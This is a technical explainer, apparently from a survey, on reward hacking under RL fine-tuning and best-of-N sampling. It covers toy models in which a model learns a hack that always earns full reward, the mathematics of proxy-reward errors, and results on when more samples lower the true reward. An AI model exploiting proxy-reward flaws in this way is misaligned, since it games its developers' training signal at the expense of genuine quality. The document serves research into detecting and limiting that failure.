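The second factor is the response's advantage. In the maths example, the average proxy reward starts at 0.44. If we treat each kind of response as a single response, the push towards good responses is 0.099 × 0.36, or about 0.036. The push towards polished but wrong ones is 0.001 × 0.56, or about 0.0006. Good responses have the smaller advantage but get a push more than 60 times as strong.

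In 2026, the alignment research group Geodesic explored this effect in a set of toy models. In one, a model can attempt tasks faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or use a hack that always earns the full reward. If both are equally likely at the start, the model ends up using the hack. If the hack is rare enough at the start, the model learns the faithful solution first, even though its reward is lower, and switches to the hack with more training. In this toy model, exact updates always reach the highest reward eventually.

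Actual training estimates each update from a limited number of samples, so chance matters too. Geodesic found that with small batches, some runs happened to sample the hack early and then learned it, even from starting points where the same number of exact updates would have led to the faithful solution. Training without a KL penalty can also exaggerate initial differences in probability between responses that the reward model scores equally. When two responses tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more likely keeps becoming more likely relative to the other, whereas the exponential tilt would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

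Geodesic is careful to say that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. Better evidence comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a model with 501 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning began, the developers measured how common a behaviour was, π, and how far its rewards were above those of the alternatives, g, in standard deviations. They then predicted its growth with an equation borrowed from population genetics:

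Rate of change of the log-odds ≈ constant × g × π(1 − π)

With the same g, a behaviour that appears in 1% of responses initially grows about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them. After fitting the constant on a single run, the developers needed only measurements from before training to predict with the equation whether an unwanted behaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. They used these predictions to reduce heavy templates and unnecessary formatting.

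A related equation predicts that the average reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of the scores among responses to the same prompt. Across 318 runs, its predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a forecast based only on the best reward among several samples.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

If training depends on the spread of scores, a reward model can rank every response correctly and still give a weak training signal. Suppose the maths example had proxy rewards of 0 for polished but wrong responses, 0.99 for ordinary ones and 1.00 for good ones. The ranking would be perfect and the scores would still run from 0 to 1. But the average would be 0.99, so the initial push towards good responses would be only 0.099 × 0.01, or about 0.001, which is 36 times weaker than with the original, flawed scores.

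Razin and colleagues describe this in terms of reward variance, the average squared distance of the proxy rewards from their mean, over responses that the language model generates. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is measured at the start of training. Reducing it by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. This applies to both the proxy and the true reward. When the variance is low, the gradient that guides training is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that it also can't grow quickly, so the model stays near its starting point for a long time.

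To test this, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. At one extreme, every pair of responses came from the language model they were about to train. At the other, every pair came from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. They made a sixth model by narrowing the gaps between the gold reward's scores without changing their order. Its accuracy was 100%, but after they put all the models' scores on a common scale, its reward variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others.

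The language model was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Its gold reward rose much more slowly when it was trained with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. But with longer training on a learned reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

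After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, while accuracy on the language model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of reward models, which included one built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, and these gains didn't carry over to the gold reward. The best of the four also differed between language models, because a reward model that separates one language model's likely responses well may barely separate another's.

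### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Because likely responses influence training so much, the same scoring error can matter a lot for one language model and very little for another. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises.

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can end on the bad response |
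| A bad response gets a middling score and starts out likelier than the best one | Harmful: training can stall on the bad response |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the model's starting average | Benign, unless it is the best response: it attracts little probability |
| A response that the model very rarely produces gets a wrong score | Benign: it has little influence on the updates |
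| A mediocre response gets a low score and starts out likelier than the best one | Can be beneficial: training no longer stalls on it |

Surprisingly, an error in the reward can help training. Shang and colleagues give an example in which one response has a true reward of 1, a more likely one has 0.8, and the others have −1. When they trained on the true rewards, the model first put nearly all its probability on the 0.8 response and stayed there. When they scored that response −1 instead, the model moved directly to the best one. The less likely the best response was at the start, the more time the error saved.

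They also prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long. If q is the starting probability of the best response, then for small q, training on the true rewards takes at least on the order of q^(−14/13) steps, while training with the helpful error takes at most on the order of 1/q. The ratio between these bounds grows slowly as q shrinks. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when q is one in a million. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact updates and responses whose features have nothing in common. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning it may not delay learning the best one.

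Polished but wrong responses fit two rows of the table, the harmful one for responses that score higher than the best response and the benign one for responses the base model seldom produces. Which row applies depends on how long training lasts. Shang and colleagues' guarantee for rare responses applies only for a limited training time, and the highest probability a response can have and still be covered shrinks exponentially as that time grows. A rare error can therefore be harmless early in training but decisive later, as the hack is in Geodesic's toy model.

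Shang and colleagues used the classification to design a new measure of reward models, harm-aware accuracy. Unlike ordinary ranking accuracy, it doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the language model's average for that prompt. If the average is 0.44, for example, a reward model isn't penalized for scoring the preferred response 0.30 and the rejected one 0.35, because training would make both less likely.

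One test trained four language models, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, using each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less gold reward than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But harm-aware accuracy's correlations with the gain stayed below 0.4, and some were negative, so it is still a weak guide to which reward model to train with. Giving more weight to test responses that the language model was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

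The classification also helps explain when partial credit works. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some cases, though, one instruction was much easier but partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing failed, so the starting probabilities don't fully explain the results.

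### Losing good responses during training

Training can stall severely even when the base model has good coverage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response a probability of at least one in six, so a search would find it within a few samples. They apply REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind most reinforcement learning methods for language models. The average reward rises at every step, but the probability of the best response first falls almost to zero as other responses gain probability. Training then needs an enormous number of steps to recover it. The scores in this problem are correct and the updates are exact, so neither reward errors nor unlucky samples cause the stall.

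A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the best possible reward, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only after the best response has become extremely rare. The researchers instead use a strong penalty but keep replacing the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so that each round makes a small, safe improvement and these improvements accumulate.

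An imperfect reward model's errors also add up over successive rounds. If every round reached its optimum, k rounds with a penalty of β would give the same distribution as a single round with a penalty of β/k, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β). In the maths example with β = 0.1, the average true reward would be 0.785 after one round, 0.615 after two and 0.258 after three. By the third round the effective β is about 0.033, below the 0.0435 at which polished but wrong responses overtake good ones.

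## Best-of-N selection: why more samples first help and then hurt

In the maths example, polished but wrong responses have the highest proxy reward, so best-of-N returns one whenever its N samples include one. Otherwise, it returns a good response if there is one, and an ordinary response only if all N samples are ordinary.

The chance that no sample is polished but wrong is 0.999^N, and the chance that all are ordinary is 0.9^N. The chance of returning a good response is therefore 0.999^N − 0.9^N. Multiplying each chance by the true reward gives the average true reward at N:

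V(N) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.999^N) + 0.9 × (0.999^N − 0.9^N) + 0.4 × 0.9^N

= 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.999^N − 0.5 × 0.9^N

| N | Ordinary | Good | Polished but wrong | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.440 | 0.449 |
| 16 | 18.5% | 79.9% | 1.6% | 0.729 | 0.795 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 94.6% | 3.9% | 0.802 | 0.861 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.819 | 0.824 |
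| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.926 | 0.394 |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.000 | 0.100 |

As N increases, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at N = 40 and falls below that of a single random draw beyond about 830 samples. The early gains come from replacing ordinary responses with good ones. They run out quickly because the chance that all N samples are ordinary, 0.9^N, soon becomes very small. The losses build up slowly because the bad response that the proxy overrates has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it rarely appears when N is small.

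With the best choice of N, best-of-N does better here than the exponential tilt, which reached at most 0.794. The tilt does worse because it responds to how far the wrong responses lead the good ones, and that lead is fairly large, at 0.2. If the lead were only 0.01, the best tilt would reach about 0.89 and do better than best-of-N.

How soon the early gains run out depends on the base model. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses this to explain why some best-of-N curves level off early and others keep rising. A weak model may produce no correct answer in a small sample, so the reward model has nothing correct to choose, while a strong model often produces one within a few attempts. With any reward model, best-of-N accuracy cannot exceed pass@N, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. In the maths example, the chance of at least one good response is 98.5% at N = 40 and practically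 100% at N = 1,000, so the later decline is entirely due to selection.

### Score quantiles and the calibration curve

The same calculation works for any reward model if we describe each response by its score quantile u, the share of the base model's responses to that prompt that score below it. The quantiles of responses sampled from the base model are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true reward of responses at quantile u.

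Take one of the N candidates and suppose its score quantile is u. It wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has the probability density N u^(N−1). Averaging the true reward over this density gives

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of best-of-N on this identity, which earlier work also used. The identity assumes that the samples are independent and that ties are rare or broken at random.

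In the maths example, Q is a step function equal to 0.4 for u below 0.9, 0.9 for u between 0.9 and 0.999, and 0.1 for u above 0.999. Under the density N u^(N−1), the quantiles between a and b have probability b^N − a^N, so the integral gives the formula for V(N) above.

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the reward model's scores. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can therefore improve the exponential tilt but has no effect on best-of-N.

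As N grows, the density concentrates near u = 1. For large N, the winner comes from the top 1/N of the score distribution about 63% of the time. With 64 samples, it comes from the top 1% nearly half the time.

The reverse is that errors in a very small top group hardly affect a small search. Gui and colleagues prove that if two calibration curves differ only in the top share δ of scores, their best-of-N values differ by at most

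(range of true rewards) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

If the polished responses in the maths example were good, with a true reward of 0.9 instead of 0.1, the average true reward would be only 0.013 higher at N = 16 but 0.51 higher at N = 1,000. For the same reason, Gui and colleagues warn that a curve that rises smoothly up to the largest N tested could still fall at larger N.

### Why the curve can fall only if Q falls

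An extra sample changes the outcome only if it scores higher than the best of the first N. Its effect then depends on how Q changes between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. For the winner to move past a given level u, the first N samples must all be below u, which has probability u^N, and the new one must be above it, which has probability 1 − u. Adding up the changes in Q with these weights gives the value of one more sample:

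V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

In the maths example, Q rises by 0.5 at u = 0.9 and falls by 0.8 at u = 0.999, so

V(N+1) − V(N) = 0.5 × 0.9^N × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.999^N × 0.001

This is positive for N up to 39 and negative from N = 40 onwards, which is why the peak is at 40.

Because the weights u^N (1 − u) are all positive, an extra sample can lower the average true reward only if Q falls somewhere as the score quantile rises. In that part of the ranking, higher-scoring responses are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

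If Q rises and then falls, V can have only one peak. In the maths example, the ratio of the expected loss from an extra sample to the expected gain is 0.016 × 1.11^N. This ratio grows by 11% with every sample, so once the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, it stays larger. Gui and colleagues prove that the same holds for every calibration curve with a single peak, because raising N always shifts weight from the rising part of the curve to the falling part. Someone who knows that Q has a single peak can therefore stop at the first N where another sample no longer helps, without checking larger values.

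The full shape theorem covers a calibration curve Q with any number of turning points. V never has more turning points than Q, and it can have fewer, since a narrow dip in Q may not produce one in V. For very large N, V moves in the same direction as the last change in Q, at the highest scores.

When V is an average over many prompts, the theorem applies to the average calibration curve. This curve can have several peaks even if each prompt's curve has only one, for example if the curves for easy prompts peak early and those for hard prompts peak late.

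### What ranking accuracy determines

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study tasks where every answer is either correct or incorrect. They show that ranking accuracy decides whether going from one sample to two helps. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct and a the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one. Best-of-2 is right if both samples are correct, or if one is correct and gets the higher score, so its accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)a. The improvement over a single sample is

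p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

A second sample therefore helps exactly when the reward model ranks correct responses above incorrect ones more than half the time.

For large N, the result depends on whether correct or incorrect responses dominate the very highest scores, which ranking accuracy barely measures. Together the two conditions give four typical curves:

| | Correct responses dominate the highest scores | Incorrect responses dominate the highest scores |
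|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy above 50% | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Ranking accuracy below 50% | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy keeps falling |

More samples can first help and then hurt when, for instance, incorrect responses score lower on average than correct ones but their scores are more spread out.

### A bound with a coverage term and an error term

These results describe the shape of the curve but require knowing Q. Huang and colleagues instead prove a bound that uses only the coverage coefficient C and the mean squared error of the reward model, written here as ε². Regret is again the average true reward of a better policy π* minus that of the search. If M is the highest possible reward, then up to constant factors

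Regret ≤ M × C × ln(M/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

once N is at least a constant times C × ln(M/ε).

The coverage term falls as 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain responses as good as those of π*. The error term grows as √N. Best-of-N only returns responses that it drew from the base model, so it is at most N times as likely as the base model to return any given response. The mean squared error over the responses it returns is therefore at most N × ε², and the average size of the error is at most √N × ε.

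In the maths example, where ε² is 0.0018, the error term is 0.27 at N = 40, while the actual average error in the returned responses is about 0.13. At N = 1,000 the error term is 1.34, which is more than the whole reward scale, so it gives no guarantee.

Balancing the two terms gives the best guarantee:

N ≈ (M × C × ln(M/ε) / ε)^(2/3)

Regret ≈ (M × C × ε² × ln(M/ε))^(1/3)

The limit that applies to every possible search, √(C × ε²)/4, shrinks faster than the best-of-N guarantee as the reward model improves. If the mean squared error falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of about 32 and the guarantee by a factor of about 10, ignoring logarithms.

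Huang and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so the gap doesn't come from a loose proof. For any N above a constant, there is a problem with good coverage on which the regret of best-of-N is at least about √(N × ε²). For every N, there is also a problem with good coverage on which the regret is at least about ε^(2/3), so no choice of N can guarantee lower regret. No algorithm has enough information to match π* when N is too small, and best-of-N picks rare responses with large errors when N is too large.

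Under uniform coverage, where C∞ is the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the coverage term becomes M × exp(−N/C∞). Because this falls exponentially with N, a fairly small N makes it negligible before the error term has grown much. With a well-chosen N, the regret is about √(C∞ × ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. This has the same dependence on ε as the lower limit on regret for any search method.

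In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that mean squared error is the wrong measure of reward model error for best-of-N, because doubling every proxy reward changes the mean squared error but not the response that best-of-N returns. They instead measure how often the proxy and true rewards disagree about which of two base-model responses is better. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the returned response is better than a fresh sample from the base model, with a tie counting as half. Under these definitions, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal.

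This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the two papers set different goals. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee small regret in true reward, since pairwise error ignores how much better one response is than another. Win rates suit tasks such as creative writing, where people can say which of two responses they prefer but a numerical true reward is hard to define.

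Drawing too many samples still hurts performance when we measure it by win rate. In the maths example, best-of-40 has a win rate of about 91% against the base model, but best-of-1,000 has only about 35%.

### When decline is inevitable

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The theorem covers best-of-N and other methods with a single setting that moves probability steadily towards responses with higher proxy rewards. It states that if the true reward is bounded, its average either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as the setting increases.

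According to Khalaf and colleagues, the true reward rises and then falls if the calibration curve slopes upwards at the lowest proxy ranks and downwards at the highest. If the curve slopes upwards at both ends, more search keeps helping, even though the reward model is imperfect. They call the opposite of reward hacking, where the true reward falls and then rises, "reward grokking".

The average true reward can turn twice as N grows, even when the true reward is bounded, so the claim that there can be only one turn is too broad. Suppose the maths example had a fourth kind of response, with a probability of one in a million, the highest proxy reward and a true reward of 0.9. The average true reward would then peak at about 0.86 near N = 40, fall to about 0.11 at N = 10,000, and climb back towards 0.9 as N reached the millions. This fits the shape theorem of Gui and colleagues, which allows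 V as many turns as Q.

The slope at the lowest ranks also doesn't determine whether search helps at first. If Q rises from 0 to 1 over the bottom tenth of scores and then falls steadily back to 0, it has the slopes that Khalaf and colleagues associate with an initial improvement. But a second sample makes the result worse, so the best N is 1. A safer version of the theorem is that V must eventually decline if Q falls at the highest scores. If Q also has a single peak and a second sample helps, V rises to one peak and then falls.

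Khalaf and colleagues deliberately created a case in which true reward eventually falls as best-of-N uses more samples. They generated 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt with Pythia-1.4B and scored them with a reward model. They treated these scores as the true reward, except in a small group of the highest-scoring responses, where they made the true reward decrease as the score increased. As N increased, the average true reward of best-of-N rose and then fell, as expected.

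A more realistic test used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold reward model. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The gold reward rose and then fell as N grew in some runs. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered the gold reward from the start, so it was best not to search.

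### Weak and strong reward models on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues tested much larger searches on GSM8K. They generated about 20,000 solutions per problem with each of several base models, then repeatedly drew random subsets to simulate best-of-N. The weakest of their four reward models was OASST, which has 1.4 billion parameters. As N grew, accuracy with OASST first rose above the base model's level but eventually fell.

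The table shows the relative change in accuracy, as a percentage, from a single sample to N = 8,192.

| Base model | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

For all four base models, generating 8,192 solutions and scoring them with OASST gave worse answers than generating one, while scoring them with either of the two strongest reward models gave clearly better answers. These gains show that a very large search can be worthwhile if the reward model is good enough for the task, although accuracy may have peaked before N = 8,192.

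The results on harder problems were less clear. On competition problems from MATH, OASST lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by about 20%, but its effect on Phi-3-Mini was within the margin of error. For some combinations of task, base model and reward model, accuracy rose throughout the range tested. Huang and colleagues suggest that in those cases the base model's responses were closer to the reward model's training data.

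### A downturn on MATH-500 and its cause

Gui and colleagues looked for downturns in a more controlled way. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each MATH-500 and GSM8K problem, and four reward models each scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Since the answers were fixed, any difference between the two curves had to come from the scores.

A fall in accuracy counted as a downturn only if the 95% confidence interval for the loss between the peak and N = 256 was entirely above zero. None of the eight curves with the question met this standard. Of the eight without it, only the curve for Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 did. Its accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points by N = 256, with an interval from 3.2 to 8.8.

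The obvious explanation is that a reward model can't judge an answer without the question. Two more versions tested this while keeping the usual conversation format. One replaced the question with "Question omitted", and the other paired each answer with the wrong question.

| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Ranking accuracy | Average accuracy of the top 1% of scores, minus that of all answers | Best N tested | Fall by N = 256 |
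|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| "Question omitted" and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 point |

Only the answer-only version had a fall that was clearly more than noise, so the missing question can't explain the fall by itself. That version also presented the answer as if the user had written it, a format unlike the conversations the reward model normally scores. Gui and colleagues consider this change an important possible cause.

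The highest-scoring answers in the failing version were shorter than the others, contained fewer equations and were less likely to give a boxed final answer, so this was not the familiar bias towards long responses. The failure also extended beyond extreme scores. The best N, calculated exactly, was 3, which suggests that the calibration curve turned at around the 75th percentile. An error that affects so many responses also lowers ranking accuracy, and Tulu's fell by 16 points.

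### Tail excess in public data

Tail excess is the average true reward of a prompt's highest-scoring responses minus the average of all its responses, averaged over prompts. For the top share w of scores, it is

Tail excess = (1/w) ∫ from 1−w to 1 of (Q(u) − μ) du

where μ is the base model's average true reward. A negative value means that the highest-scoring responses are worse on average than a random response. Because it depends only on the ranking, rescaling the scores leaves it unchanged, but calculating it requires knowing the true rewards.

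The choice of w determines which search sizes the measure describes. In the maths example, the tail excess is +0.34 for the top 12.5% of scores (a search with roughly 8 samples) and +0.37 for the top 1% (roughly 100 samples), but −0.35 for the top 0.1% (roughly 1,000 samples).

Gui and colleagues calculated tail excess on PPE, a public dataset with 32 responses to each prompt from four language models. It covers mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, programming and following precise instructions. They used 13 reward models on these five tasks, which gave 65 combinations. For each prompt, they compared the four highest-scoring responses with all 32, so w was 12.5%.

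Only six of the 65 combinations had a negative tail excess. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming tasks.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess | Best N up to 32 | Accuracy lost between best N and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |
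| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |

Eurus-7B was the only one of the 65 reward models with a statistically supported rise in accuracy followed by a fall. The four reward models that did best at N = 1 ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so even a second sample lowered accuracy. One of them, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent this.

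The incorrect programs with the highest scores were usually well presented. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and they were more likely to run without syntax errors, document the main function and include an explanation outside the code. They resemble the polished but wrong responses in the maths example, although Gui and colleagues caution that these features may not have caused the high scores.

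The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. On responses from Llama-3-8B, Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points after the peak. On responses from Claude 3 Haiku, its tail excess was −12.7 points, and its accuracy fell by 17.8 points. The other five reward models also had a negative tail excess for some language models and a positive one for others. An N that is safe for one language model may therefore be harmful for another, even with the same reward model and task.

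### Does ranking accuracy miss the problem?

Gui and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overlook failures at the highest scores because they average over all responses. To test whether tail excess gives better warning, they split the prompts for each combination in half. They used one half to calculate tail excess and choose a limit on N, and the other to check whether the limit improved accuracy. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 cases in total. The limit clearly helped in only nine, eight in programming and one in science.

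Tail excess predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.983. Given one case where the limit clearly helped and one where it didn't, tail excess rates the first as riskier 98.3% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.972. The difference of 0.012 has a confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.042, so it could easily be due to chance. A measure based only on the spread of the highest scores had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing.

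These results weaken the claim that average measures miss the problem in practice. The reward models that did badly at the top of the ranking also had low ranking accuracy, so an ordinary benchmark on the same task would have been nearly as useful for spotting the problem. Gui and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that ranking accuracy can't rule out a failure. In one of their simulations, best-of-N got substantially worse even though ranking accuracy was 82.8%.

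The test also covered only small searches. With 32 responses per prompt, a problem shows up only if it affects a fairly large share of high-scoring responses, and a problem that common usually lowers ranking accuracy too. Both measures could miss a rarer problem. In the maths example, ranking accuracy is 98.9% and the tail excess for the top 12.5% of scores is strongly positive, yet best-of-1,000 is worse than a single sample. Finding that problem would take thousands of graded responses per prompt.

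## How the tail of the reward errors decides the outcome of heavy selection

As N grows, best-of-N returns responses with higher proxy rewards. A response can have a very high proxy reward because it is very good, or because the reward model made a large error in its favour. Which explanation is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### Light and heavy tails

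Under a standard normal distribution, a value above 5 has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million, and a value above 10 has a probability of about 1 in 10^23. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but large values are far more common. A value above 5 has a probability of about 1 in 130, and a value above 10 about 1 in 940. Doubling a large threshold makes values above it only about eight times rarer.

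*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero. Student's t is heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is light-tailed. The Laplace distribution, whose density falls as e^(−x/b) for some scale b, is only just light-tailed.

Suppose half of the base model's responses are correct, with a true reward of 1, and half are incorrect, with a true reward of 0. The reward model adds a random error to each true reward. A response with a score of 10 is then either correct with an error of 9 or incorrect with an error of 10. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the response is almost certainly correct. If errors follow Student's t, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely,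 so the response has about a 60% chance of being correct.

| Score | Chance correct, normal errors | Chance correct, Laplace errors (b = 1) | Chance correct, Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 85.8% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73.1% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73.1% | 60.1% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73.1% | 51.0% |

When the reward errors follow a Student's t distribution, a score of 2.3 is the strongest evidence that an answer is correct. Above 2.3, the evidence weakens as the score rises, and a response that scores 100 is little more likely to be correct than a random one.

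### Three outcomes when errors are independent of quality

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the true reward R has a lowest and a highest possible value, and that the error is independent of it, so good and bad responses get errors from the same distribution. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls when the error is very large. As N grows, the average true reward of best-of-N approaches

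average of (R × e^(λR)) / average of e^(λR)

where both averages are over base-model responses. One more unit of true reward means that a response needs one unit less of error to reach a given score, and λ measures how much more likely that makes it.

For normal errors, λ grows without limit and best-of-N approaches the highest possible true reward. For Laplace errors, λ is 1/b, and the true reward levels off between the base average and the maximum. The limit is the average true reward that an exponential tilt with β = b would give if it used the true reward instead of the proxy. For Student's t and similar heavy-tailed errors, λ is zero, and the true reward returns to the base average.

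Selection can approach these limits quickly or slowly. In the example with Laplace errors, ten samples are enough to come within 1.5 percentage points of the 73.1% plateau, so more samples add little. With normal errors, more samples always help, but by smaller and smaller amounts. If true rewards are spread evenly up to the maximum, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln N) when the number of samples, N, is large. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 therefore closes about 30% of the gap that remained at 100.

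With Student's t errors, accuracy in the example rises from 50% to a peak of about 73% at N = 11, then falls to about 66% at N = 100, 58% at N = 1,000 and 54% at N = 10,000. Gui and colleagues find that the best N depends mainly on how heavy the tail is. The best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five (fewer degrees of freedom mean a heavier tail). Tripling the size of every error lowers the peak but hardly changes the best N.

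A more accurate reward model delays the decline but does not prevent it. In simulations with very heavy-tailed errors (2.5 degrees of freedom), raising the correlation between proxy and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in true reward from N = 12 to N = 32. The fall from the peak to N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true reward. With nearly normal errors (30 degrees of freedom), the true reward was still rising at N = 512. The theorem implies that it must eventually fall, but only at an N far larger than any tested.

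Heavy-tailed errors eventually have the same effect even when they are very rare. Suppose one response in a million gets a Student's t error and all the others get normal errors. For N up to 1,000, this changes the average true reward by at most 0.1% of the reward range. But with enough samples, responses with heavy-tailed errors get nearly all of the highest scores, and the average true reward from best-of-N returns to the base average.

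*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about measures in general. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between the measure and the goal weakens very slowly if the errors are normally distributed, but can become negative if they follow a power law.

### Errors that are largest on bad responses

The reassuring result for normal errors depends on the errors being equally large for correct and incorrect responses. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on correct responses and 1 on incorrect ones, and that the two kinds of response are again equally common. A response with a score of 2 is still twice as likely to be correct as incorrect. But a score of 3 requires an error of four standard deviations for a correct response and only three for an incorrect one, so a response with that score is about 17 times as likely to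 be incorrect as correct. At a score of 5, it is over 100 million times as likely to be incorrect.

Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal but their spread depends on the true reward, then as N grows, best-of-N selects responses with whichever true reward has the widest errors. If that reward is below the base average, a large search is worse than a random draw. In the exponent of the normal density, for a large score s, the spread σ affects a term of size s²/(2σ²), while the true reward affects only terms of size s. Even a small difference in spread therefore outweighs the difference in true reward once s is large enough.

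They tested this with true rewards spread evenly from −1.73 to 1.73 and errors about seven times as wide on the worst responses as on the best. When the correlation between proxy and true reward was 0.5, the average true reward peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by 1.94 at N = 512. The peak can't have been above 1.73, so the average at N = 512 was at most −0.21, which is worse than the average of 0 from choosing at random. With correlations of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the peak came at N = 6, 12 and 32, respectively. With 0.9 and 0.95, there was no clear fall by N = 512. When they made errors widest on the best responses instead, the true reward was highest at N = 512 in all six tests.

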